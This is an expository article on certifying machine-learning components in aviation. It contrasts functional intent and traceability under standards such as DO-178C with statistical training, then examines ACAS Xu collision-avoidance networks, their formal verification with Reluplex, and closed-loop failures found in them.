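# Machine learning and functional intent in the certification of safety-critical systems

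## What certification asks for and what a learned model provides

Certification is the procedure by which a third party, often a government authority, gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Developers of aircraft, trains and other systems whose failure can kill people go through some version of it before the system enters service. They have to state what each function is for and show that the finished product does that job without doing anything harmful. They are trying to capture functional intent, which is what the people responsible for a system want a function to do in the conditions where it will operate.

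Machine learning makes this harder because nobody writes down the rule by which a learned model tells, for example, a runway from a road. Engineers collect examples, and an optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs agree with them. The resulting behaviour can match the examples very well and still differ from the intent. The most detailed work on this problem is in aviation, and nearly all of it concerns models that developers train in advance and freeze before use. Regulators have put off the harder case of models that keep learning in operation.

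### From intent to tested code

In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation* (2025), NASA researcher Neogi writes that aircraft certification aims to assure that items perform their intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition, and that unintended functions are improbable. Thrust reversers illustrate how engineers pursue both aims. They turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, and they should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Rob Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses this function as his example in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019) because no programmer can code from that requirement as it stands. Someone must first decide how the software will detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

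The work runs through three levels of engineering, which *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists as the aircraft function, the system or subsystem, and the item, meaning a single piece of software or hardware. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), from the standards body SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, including validation (checking that the requirements are the right ones) and verification (checking that the product meets them). In machine learning, by contrast, a "validation set" is a batch of data that developers use to tune a model during training. DO-178C, listed in European documents as ED-12C, covers software items, from requirements through design and code to tests. DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware. Authorities in the United States and Europe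 accept these standards as ways of complying with much shorter regulations, which essentially require a system to perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions.

Before they settle on a design, safety engineers ask what would happen if the function failed. The severity of the failure determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work. Goodloe's NASA slides, *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, list level A for catastrophic failure conditions, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no safety effect. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can bring an aircraft down, so software that decides whether the aircraft is on the ground would be near the top of this scale.

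Certification also sets a numerical target. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), catastrophic failure conditions had to be "extremely improbable". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), gives the requirements for a highly critical function on a large transport aircraft, such as flight control. No single failure may cause the loss of the function, and the rate of loss must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour.

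The assurance level for flight software sets how strictly developers must plan, review and test it, on the reasoning that stricter rules leave fewer errors. Developers do not demonstrate by measurement that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a hardware part from repeated trials because it fails at random, but software errors are systematic, meaning that they are in the code from the start. The case for the software therefore rests on its development process, and it holds only as far as people can follow and check each step.

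Traceability lets them check this by documenting links from each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, and back. Suppose the system engineers decide that the software may report "on ground" only when two switches, one on each main undercarriage strut, both sense the aircraft's weight. Developers turn that requirement into a design and then into a few lines of code. Testers write their tests from the requirement and don't use the code to determine the right answers. Reviewers can then spot a forgotten requirement, because no code traces to it. They will also question any line of code that traces to no requirement, because it may be unintended behaviour. Tracing code back to requirements therefore contributes much to Neogi's second aim.

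### A claim about every case and a claim about the average

The difference between this kind of evidence and what training supplies shows most clearly in symbols. Let D be the set of conditions in which a function has to work, f the function as built, and P a property that ties an output to its input. A requirement then has the form

for every x in D: P(x, f(x)).

For the reversers, x would contain the switch signals and wheel speeds, and P would fail whenever f returned "on ground" for an aircraft in the air. For a learned component, D is the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which the component must work as intended. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving. A runway detector's ODD might specify a range of distances, approach angles, light levels and weather conditions.

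Training starts elsewhere. Developers have n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is the label, the answer that they regard as correct for xᵢ. They choose a loss function L that scores the disagreement between an output and a label, and the training program searches a family of functions for one with a low average loss,

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

What they would like to know is the expected loss on new cases, R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], where the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Generalisation is the name for how well a model performs on inputs that it was not trained on, and statistical learning theory has results about it of the following kind: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

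R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + ε(n, f, δ).

The margin ε shrinks as the number of training examples grows and widens with the complexity of the model, and it can be too wide to be useful. In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues apply one classical bound to a model with a complexity measure of 10⁵, which they offer as typical of deep learning, and find that a margin of about 10⁻⁵ would require around 10¹⁵ training examples. Theorists have proved tighter bounds for some cases, and Delseny and colleagues regard the problem as open research.

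Even a perfect bound, with ε equal to zero and R(f) known exactly, would not yield the requirement either. R(f) is an average, so an error rate of one in a thousand gives the same value whether the errors are spread over the whole domain or concentrated in one part of it. R(f) also depends on how often each condition occurs in the data, whereas D lists the conditions that count regardless of frequency, so a condition in D that never appeared in the data has no effect on R(f). And L measures disagreement with labels, which matches violation of P only if the labels and the loss express the property exactly. Conversely, a model that satisfies P for every x in D makes no violations on any sample from D, however the sample is drawn.

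If developers test a runway detector on 1,000,000 images, and it is wrong on all 1,000 that show a wet runway under a low sun but right on the rest, its accuracy is 99.9%. Yet it never works in that condition, which is inside its operational design domain (ODD). In general, the overall error rate is R = Σ pₖRₖ, where pₖ is the share of condition k and Rₖ is the error rate within it, so a condition with a share of 0.001 adds only 0.001 to the total even if its error rate is 1. The total changes with the shares. At a coastal airport where a tenth of the approaches meet a wet runway and a low sun, the same detector would be wrong 10% of the time.

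The example is artificial, but training does push models in that direction. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US consensus study, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Developers discover this when the mix of cases changes, such as when a medical imaging system from a university hospital is moved to a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

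Testing on a random sample can easily miss rare conditions. If one image in a thousand shows a wet runway under a low sun, a random sample of a thousand images has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none. Even a perfect test result supports only a limited claim. A detector with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Passing a thousand tests therefore supports a claim of at most about three failures in a thousand uses (0.299%). Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion tests without a failure, and if each test were an hour of flight, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to complete them. These figures assume that the tests resemble actual use and are independent,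 so a thousand consecutive video frames from one landing should count as closer to one test than to a thousand.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, which is much of the reason aviation relies on disciplined development as evidence that software is safe. With a learned model, the development process also provides less evidence, so the safety case depends more on tests that are not sufficient to support it.

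Test-set error rates are measured per case and in-service failure rates per hour, so converting one into the other depends on how often cases arise. Delseny and colleagues convert them for a pedestrian detector that misses one case in a thousand. In a city, with an obstacle to recognise every minute, the detector has 60 × 10⁻³, or 0.06, failures per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector has 0.001 failures per hour. Both rates are many orders of magnitude above the aircraft target.

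An engineer could fairly reply that a component's error rate is not the system's failure rate, because systems have backups, cross-checks and pilots. Neogi argues that safety is not an intrinsic property of a machine-learned component, which may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. Delseny and colleagues conclude that where a model's errors are far more frequent than the acceptable risk, stricter development of the model will not solve the problem, and designers must add an independent means at system level to filter the errors out. This is probably the most useful reply available, but Goodloe points out that a runtime check needs something to check against. If the only specification is a large data set of images, engineers have no actionable rule to put into the monitor. System-level protection is therefore most applicable to functions that engineers could have specified anyway.

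Engineers could also try to infer how a model behaves between the examples. Neogi observes that a few tests of a physical component reveal a great deal, because physical behaviour is continuous and engineers can infer what happens between the tested points. According to the National Academies report, the safety of learned models depends on a similar assumption of smoothness, that an input lying between training examples gets a response lying between theirs. How much this helps depends heavily on the number of inputs. With three numerical inputs and ten values of each, a grid over the domain has 1,000 points, and an engineer can try to bound how much the output changes between neighbouring points. With ten values for each pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale image, the grid has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points.

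### Where intent gets lost

In problem formalisation, which comes before any training, developers must turn the intended function into defined inputs and outputs, operating conditions, an objective to optimise and acceptance criteria. Intent can be lost when they write the requirements and when they translate those requirements into data, labels and a loss function. It can be lost again in training, when the model learns from the data.

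Requirements failed to capture all of an engineer's intent long before machine learning, and people repair them by asking what they were meant to achieve. Ashmore's reverser example shows this. If a requirement defines "on the ground" as a signal from both weight switches, it fails when one switch is damaged. An engineer might then also accept a signal from a single switch if the wheel on that side is turning above some speed. But the intent applies in all weather, and an aircraft landing in a crosswind can be banked, with its weight on one strut, while on a wet runway the wheel may aquaplane and not turn.

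Requirements for perception can't be fully written down. Delseny and colleagues use the term specifiability for the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. In their example, a dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" restores the intent, but the dictionary then defines "person" in terms of "human", and following the definitions further never yields anything that a program could test for in an image. They concede that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but it does more damage here because the concept in the requirement is so far removed from the pixels the system receives. Vidot and colleagues find the same problem with runways, because no text or conventional model can set out every way in which a runway may look across all sensors,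 weather and light.

So engineers use examples instead, which creates the gap between requirements and data. The National Academies report treats the training set as a learned component's specification, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Delseny and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2021 that the data set is part of the specification and has to meet the same standards as any other part, including correctness, completeness and consistency. These standards are hard to meet in practice. To check completeness, for example, someone has to describe the ODD thoroughly and then show that the data represent it. Where the distribution of real conditions is unknown, as the white paper notes, no one can demonstrate that a sample represents it.

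The labels and the loss function can be wrong even when the images are well chosen. An annotator who forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian has, in effect, written a false requirement. The usual loss functions treat a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected one as equal errors, though the miss may injure somebody and the false detection leads to needless hard braking. Developers can weight the errors by their consequences, and the National Academies report recommends doing so by scenario, but somebody then has to put a number on each harm, which is a safety judgement even though it looks like a technical setting in most projects.

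Even when the data, labels and loss are ideal, the trained model can depart from what its developers intended. Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error. The true function may lie outside the family of functions that the developers chose to search, a finite sample may point to the wrong member of the family, and the optimiser may stop before it reaches the best one. A fourth problem, which overlaps with these, is that a model can fit its examples by relying on an irrelevant feature. The National Academies report describes a classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear. Test images from the same collection would contain the same snow, so the test score would be as good as the training score. To catch the error, testers would have to suspect it first and then, for instance, change the backgrounds.

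*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 papers, contrasts conventional programming, which is deductive, with machine learning, which is inductive. Programmers write the rules that determine a conventional program's behaviour, whereas machine learning derives the rules from examples. The review concludes that an algorithm can therefore work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

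### Coverage without branches

Conventional software has a further safeguard against behaviour that nobody asked for, called structural coverage, which fails for neural networks. Under DO-178C, developers run tests written from the requirements and record which parts of the code those tests exercise. For the most critical software, they must also meet modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a line of reverser code that reads "switch closed and wheel speed above threshold", three tests are enough, one with both conditions true, one with only the switch open and one with only the wheel too slow. If a branch of the code never runs under tests written from the requirements, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not exist, and somebody has to find out which.

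The code of a neural network has hardly any branches. In each layer, a few loops multiply the inputs by stored numbers (the weights), add up the results and pass each sum through a simple function. Every input goes through the same instructions, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network with random weights would score as well as a carefully trained one, because the distinctions that a programmer would have written as branches are in the weights, which coverage tools do not measure.

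Coverage is also hard to define by recording which of the network's internal units are active for a given input. A network with 300 units that are either on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, and nothing connects any one of them to a requirement. Neogi considers it still unclear what coverage means for such components. Traceability fails for the same reason. An engineer can point to the line of code that implements the wheel-speed threshold, but as Vidot and colleagues explain, a trained network is one long arithmetical expression, and no weight in it corresponds to a requirement. The measures that aviation uses to rule out unintended behaviour are therefore less effective for learned components, where such behaviour is more likely.

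Some techniques are affected less than others. Delseny and colleagues point out that a decision tree, a learned model that reaches its answer through explicit questions, can be written out in full, and that its questions can serve as detailed software requirements. They also looked for precedents among statistical methods that authorities already accept. The closest was the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and depends heavily on data about the noise. Authorities accept it under a standard specific to the function, with prescribed tests. But a Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a physical model of what it estimates, while a camera-based detector has many inputs and no such model.

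Symbolic AI avoids this problem. It reasons over knowledge that people have written explicitly as facts, rules or logic, so a reviewer can link each rule to the requirement behind it. But somebody has to be able to write the rules, and the pedestrian example suggests that this soon becomes impossible for raw images. Hybrid AI combines learned and symbolic components in an attempt to use written knowledge where it is available and learn the rest.

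### Stating the problem, then listing the cases

Two industry reports described these problems. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative, finished a report on machine learning in May 2020. In April 2021 the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (ER-022/AIR6988). Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its six concerns: existing assurance methods do not address specifications made of data; data-driven development disrupts requirements capture and traceability; gaps in training data can lead to unintended behaviour; such behaviour is hard to predict and detect; people may be unable to interpret what a model does; and probabilistic components fit poorly with deterministic ones. Both reports concluded that traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. The joint working group behind the Statement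 of Concerns then began drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, around a W-shaped development process.

Goodloe distinguishes two kinds of use, which helps show which functions this problem affects most. In the first, a conventional program would work and machine learning is merely cheaper or more compact, so engineers can derive a specification of what the model should and should not do. In the second, nobody knows how to build the function conventionally, and the large data set is the only specification. Most of what certification needs can be recovered in the first case. For the second, Neogi leaves open whether anyone can extract an actionable specification from a data set, and she advises starting with functions that have clear requirements and outputs that are easy to check.

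Ashmore's proposal is more modest and applies to both. He argues that thinking about the intent behind a requirement is worthwhile even when it does not lead to a formal decomposition that a programmer could code, because it produces a list of cases that matter, such as a damaged switch, a crosswind or a wet runway. For each case, the developers can then ask how the training data represents it and how the verification activities address it. This reveals cases with no images, or with images but no tests, which an accuracy figure would have hidden. A table of these cases would have shown a 100% failure rate for the wet runway under a low sun. Arguing from intent has parallels in a NASA report on validated functional intent.

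Ashmore admits that the questions can be hard to answer, since data on some system failures are difficult or even unethical to obtain. The list also contains only what somebody thought of, as do conventional requirements, but it is still better than a data set that nobody has examined case by case.

The National Academies report turns much the same thought into a development method. Designers begin with a catalogue that divides the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway. They specify the amount and variety of training data for each one, and set stricter error targets where the harm would be worse. A separate team specifies and collects its own data for verification. In symbols, the single average gives way to a set of conditions,

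for every scenario k: Rₖ(f) ≤ τₖ,

where τₖ is the error that the designers can tolerate in scenario k. This sits between the requirement and the training objective. A model can no longer buy accuracy in common scenarios with failure in rare ones, though inside each scenario the claim is still about an average, and a scenario that is too broad can hide a bad corner as the whole data set did. The cost is considerable as well. With 200 scenarios, the 3/n rule calls for 200,000 clean tests to support a failure rate of 0.3% in each.

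The report concludes that current machine-learned components are not good enough for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight, and that developers must redesign them to hold verified levels of accuracy throughout the operating domain. It also acknowledges that part of the argument cannot be completed before deployment. In an open environment, new kinds of object appear even inside the declared domain, and nobody can check in advance whether the training data varied in all the ways that will matter. The report therefore calls for an outer loop in which operators detect novelties and developers collect data on them and retrain the model. Because each retraining produces a different f, the thousand clean tests are evidence only about the old one.

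## Aircraft collision avoidance: decision tables compressed into neural networks

Engineers can specify a collision avoidance function much more precisely than a camera-based one, because a few numbers adequately describe two aircraft on converging courses, while nobody can list everything a runway might look like. For ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from other traffic, they posed the task as an optimisation problem, solved it, and stored the solution in a very large table. Researchers later proposed compressing the table into neural networks to save memory.

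Goodloe's slides describe uses like this one, where a conventional program would work and a learned model is merely more compact. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) calls this the "simplest situation" for certification, because engineers have a "golden truth" to check the model against. If a learned component cannot be certified here, one that detects pedestrians is unlikely to be certifiable.

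### Posing the problem and solving it

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, developed to improve on TCAS, the system that all large commercial aircraft must now carry. It flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. Once a second, it gives the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn is necessary; weak left or weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second; or strong left or strong right, at 3 degrees per second.

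The designers posed the task as a Markov decision process, which describes repeated choices under uncertainty by means of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. The actions are the five advisories. A state consists of seven variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
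- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

Aircraft do not fly exactly as predicted, so the transition probabilities give, for each state and advisory, the chance of each possible state one second later. The costs penalize what the designers want to avoid, above all a near mid-air collision, but also disruptive alerts. In a Markov process the probabilities and costs may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the previous advisory for the designers to penalize switching from a left turn to a right one.

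Dynamic programming then computes a score Q for every combination of state s and advisory a, which satisfies

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost and T the transition probability. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum over the next advisory a′. A score is thus the expected total cost of issuing advisory a now and the best advisory every second after that, and the lowest score wins. (Some of the papers reverse the sign, so that the highest wins.)

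To illustrate the scores with invented numbers, suppose that a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000, a turn advisory carries a penalty of 1, and one advisory is enough. If a strong left turn leaves a 0.90% chance of a near collision, its score is 1 + 0.0090 × 1,000 = 10.0. A strong right turn that leaves a 0.92% chance scores 10.2, so the system advises left.

Sensors can't determine the exact state, so a filter supplies several possible states with weights, and the system chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score. The scores therefore need to be accurate, in addition to identifying the right advisory in each state.

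The table in Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, has 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. It takes up more than 2 GB, even after the developers shrank the original by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so a solution should run on older computers. There is no formal storage limit for these computers, but Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

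### Training networks to imitate the table

The single network trained in the 2016 work has seven inputs, one for each state variable, and five outputs, one for each score. Its roughly 600,000 parameters take up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the memory the table needs, but computing an advisory took much longer than looking one up. In 2018 Julian and colleagues divided the table by the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs. Together the networks need about as much memory as the single network, and computing an advisory with them is slightly faster than looking it up in the table.

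The table is the entire training set, and developers can compare the network with it in all 120 million states, so the usual doubt about whether training examples represent real conditions does not arise in the same form. Training the network to imitate the table is still difficult, because small errors in the scores can change the advisory.

The two scores above are 10.0 for left and 10.2 for right. If the network's output is 0.15 too high for left and 0.15 too low for right, its scores are 10.15 and 10.05, and the advisory changes from left to right. If the errors go the other way, the scores are 9.85 and 10.35, and the advisory stays left. The mean squared error, a common loss function for training networks to predict numbers, is 0.0225 in both cases. In general, if every error is at most ε, the choice between two advisories is certain to stay the same only where their original scores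 differ by more than 2ε, which is 0.3 here.

Close scores are common in the table, so the researchers used an asymmetric loss function, which penalises an error more heavily if it makes the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time with this loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary one. Across all advisories, the 2016 network still chose a different advisory from the table's in 2.07% of states, or about 2.5 million states.

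Losses from wrong advisories can add up, because the same network issues every advisory. In the example, reversing one close decision raises the chance of a near collision by only 0.02 percentage points, but that figure assumes that every later advisory will be the best one. Measured by the table's scores, a wrong choice loses at most 2ε, so T choices can lose up to 2εT. With ε = 0.15 and 60 advisories, the bound is 18, which is more than the original score of 10. Actual losses would probably be far smaller, but a limit on the size of the errors does not guarantee that.

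"Faithful to the table" is therefore too vague a requirement to check. Developers could require the network's scores to be close to the table's, but some advisories will still differ. They could instead require the same advisory in every state of the table, but real encounters fall between those states. There the original system uses the nearest entry, while the network computes a smooth function, and the two disagree even if they match at every entry.

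The network's smooth function sometimes performs better than the table. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that the network lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision from 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.272 × 10⁻⁴. In one encounter from the 2018 work, the networks issue an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and keep the aircraft from coming too close, which the table would not have done. Under a strict requirement to match the table, that alert would be an error.

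The 2018 work also shows that a network can agree with the stored table but agree less well with the table as designers use it. Designers adjust the table's scores during operation through "online costs", one of which discourages the system from ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the networks' best and second-best scores, so adjustments that changed the table's advisory often failed to change the networks'. Julian and colleagues fixed this by training on the advisories that the table gives after adjustment. They also removed a penalty that changes abruptly from the training data and applied it to the networks' output instead. In simulation, the first set of 45 networks had a near-collision probability about 25% above the table's, and the final set's was slightly below it. The final networks still reversed their advisories more often than the table,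 in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%.

### Proving properties of single outputs

Simulation alone cannot show that a network is safe in every encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that simulations evaluate a finite number of encounters, and a network's output can change anywhere between them. The alternative is to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for the 45 networks, which they describe as an early prototype.

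Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once it is fixed which units are "on" (positive) and which are "off" (zero), the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the simplex algorithm can determine whether they have a solution in a given region. Trying every on-off pattern is impractical with 300 hidden units, so Reluplex begins without fixing any of them. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to disagree, repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after several failed repairs. Katz and colleagues list how deeply the splits were nested for each property, averaged over the networks they tested for it, and the highest figure is 69, well below the 300 units.

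To check a property, the engineer uses the solver to search for a counterexample, an input that violates it. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the input region being checked. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on a single network. Researchers working on road-scene detection write similar logical constraints on a network's outputs.

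| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples in 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
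| Consistent advisories in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

These results are much stronger than a test score. A proof for an intruder directly ahead covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in its region, including those that would never have been simulated. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing time in total.

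The counterexamples are at least as informative. The one in the last row is an input on which the network disagreed with the decision table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But they decided that the 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the ownship is already turning, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. In that case the fault was in the property. The solver did the verification by checking the networks against the property, and people then had to do the validation by deciding what behaviour they had intended.

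Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would be too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected for them, but they acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee any of the results marked "proved" in the table.

### Following the aircraft through an encounter

None of the ten properties mentions a collision. Each concerns one output at one moment, whereas the intent concerns what happens to two aircraft over a minute or more. If F describes how the aircraft move in one second, f is the advisory system and U is the set of near collisions, the intent has the form

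for every starting state s₀ and every time t: sₜ is not in U, where sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, f(sₜ)).

A property of f alone can hold everywhere in its region without showing that following the advisories avoids collisions. For example, one proved property is that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated between weak left and weak right every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on and collide. Katz and colleagues did not claim that their proofs ruled out collisions, and they suggested combining their method with an analysis of whether following the advisories avoids them.

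In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such a closed-loop analysis, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the networks' next input. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so a failure under them cannot be attributed to sensor error, imperfect response to advisories or intruder manoeuvres.

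The researchers worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. They divided all such states into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this step until either no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, the limit of the system's range. If the search reached that limit, an encounter could start normally and end in a near collision. Because they had rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, they then replayed each failure on the original networks to check that it also occurred without rounding.

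The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the ownship is slow and the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still come too close. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Either fix would change how the designers defined the problem. Making the networks imitate the table more closely would not help.

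In a more disturbing failure, the intruder is approaching from behind and the ownship is already moving away from its path, but the system turns the ownship back into it. Without the system there would have been no conflict. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely root cause.

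They did prove safety for a narrower domain. When the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs is safe against every intruder that meets the assumptions. Those speeds are roughly 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof has little practical use for a drone. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a failure in the original networks.

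For comparison, they ran random simulations without sensor noise. A batch of 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude contained about 17 failures on average, nearly all with a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, a batch contained 0.07 failures on average, so most batches would have contained none. The failures matter for certification, which covers all foreseeable conditions in the domain, because they lie within the speeds and distances on which the researchers had trained the networks. This is true even though such encounters are rare and the networks were only a prototype.

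Bak and Tran showed that collisions can still occur when properties of the networks' single outputs have been proved. They did not analyse the table, so it is unclear from their results how many of the failures also occur with it. Cofer (2023) reports unintended behaviour in a collision avoidance network that is not one of these 45, which does not turn the ownship away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed the closed-loop problem as a standard benchmark because researchers usually consider ACAS Xu only one output at a time.

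Much of the recent work still improves the tools for checking single outputs. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses the 45 networks as a benchmark for incremental verification, in which engineers who compress a network further can draw on the earlier proof instead of starting again. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. Neither paper helps engineers judge whether they are checking the right properties.

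*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) comes closer to the system-level intent. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each state, and a proof about the system's motion shows that a system that obeys the rule stays safe indefinitely. Verifying that each output of the network stays inside the envelope is then enough to establish that the whole system is safe, provided that somebody has first derived the property to check from the motion. Teuber extends such guarantees to controllers with limited-precision arithmetic by treating the rounding errors as an opponent in a game, which addresses the kind of gap that Katz and colleagues had left open.

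### Keeping the table where the network disagrees

A different response is to accept the table as the specification and guarantee that the system never departs from it. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) object that the ten Reluplex properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and are not enough for certification. The tables are part of that standard, so Damour and colleagues propose a hybrid design that uses neural networks where the networks provably agree with the tables and keeps the original entries everywhere else.

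The researchers trained the networks on the whole table and measured accuracy on the same data. Developers normally avoid this because it rewards memorising, but these networks were meant to memorise the table. The researchers also measured accuracy separately at short range, because the table's advisory beyond 10,000 feet is "clear of conflict" 95% of the time, and a network that always gave that advisory would be 95% accurate there. Below 5,000 feet, that share falls to 15%, and most of the other advisories are strong turns. Accuracy dropped as the range shortened. At very short range, the scores of different advisories are so close that the network has difficulty reproducing their order.

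Next, the researchers divided the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box B they checked that

advisories of the network anywhere in B ⊆ advisories of the table in B.

In 87% of boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, and the network must produce that advisory throughout the box. In the rest, the network may produce any of the corner advisories. A fast tool called DeepPoly settled the easy boxes. It overestimates the network's range of outputs, so it is reliable when it confirms that a box meets the requirement, but it often gives no answer. Reluplex and a similar exact solver then worked on the remaining boxes, which took between 48 and 63 hours depending on the network.

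In operation, a check module finds the box containing the current state. If the network passed the check there, the system uses the network. Otherwise, it uses the stored part of the table, which the researchers call the safety net. Each stored box takes up 24 bytes. The boxes where the check failed take up 974 kB for the networks from the earlier research and about 4 kB for each of the two network designs that Damour and colleagues selected, so the fallback adds little memory.

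This solves much of the problem of imitation, but it has limits. If a box's corners include both strong left and strong right, the check accepts either, and such boxes lie where the decision is most delicate. The researchers also checked only 304,000 of the nearly 37 billion boxes in the full input space, covering aircraft at the same altitude and at one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. They argue that this is the worst case most of the time, since slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. Bak and Tran's results give reason for caution, because the failures they found depended heavily on speed and often involved two very different speeds.

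*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, uses collision avoidance to illustrate how developers can declare an operating domain.

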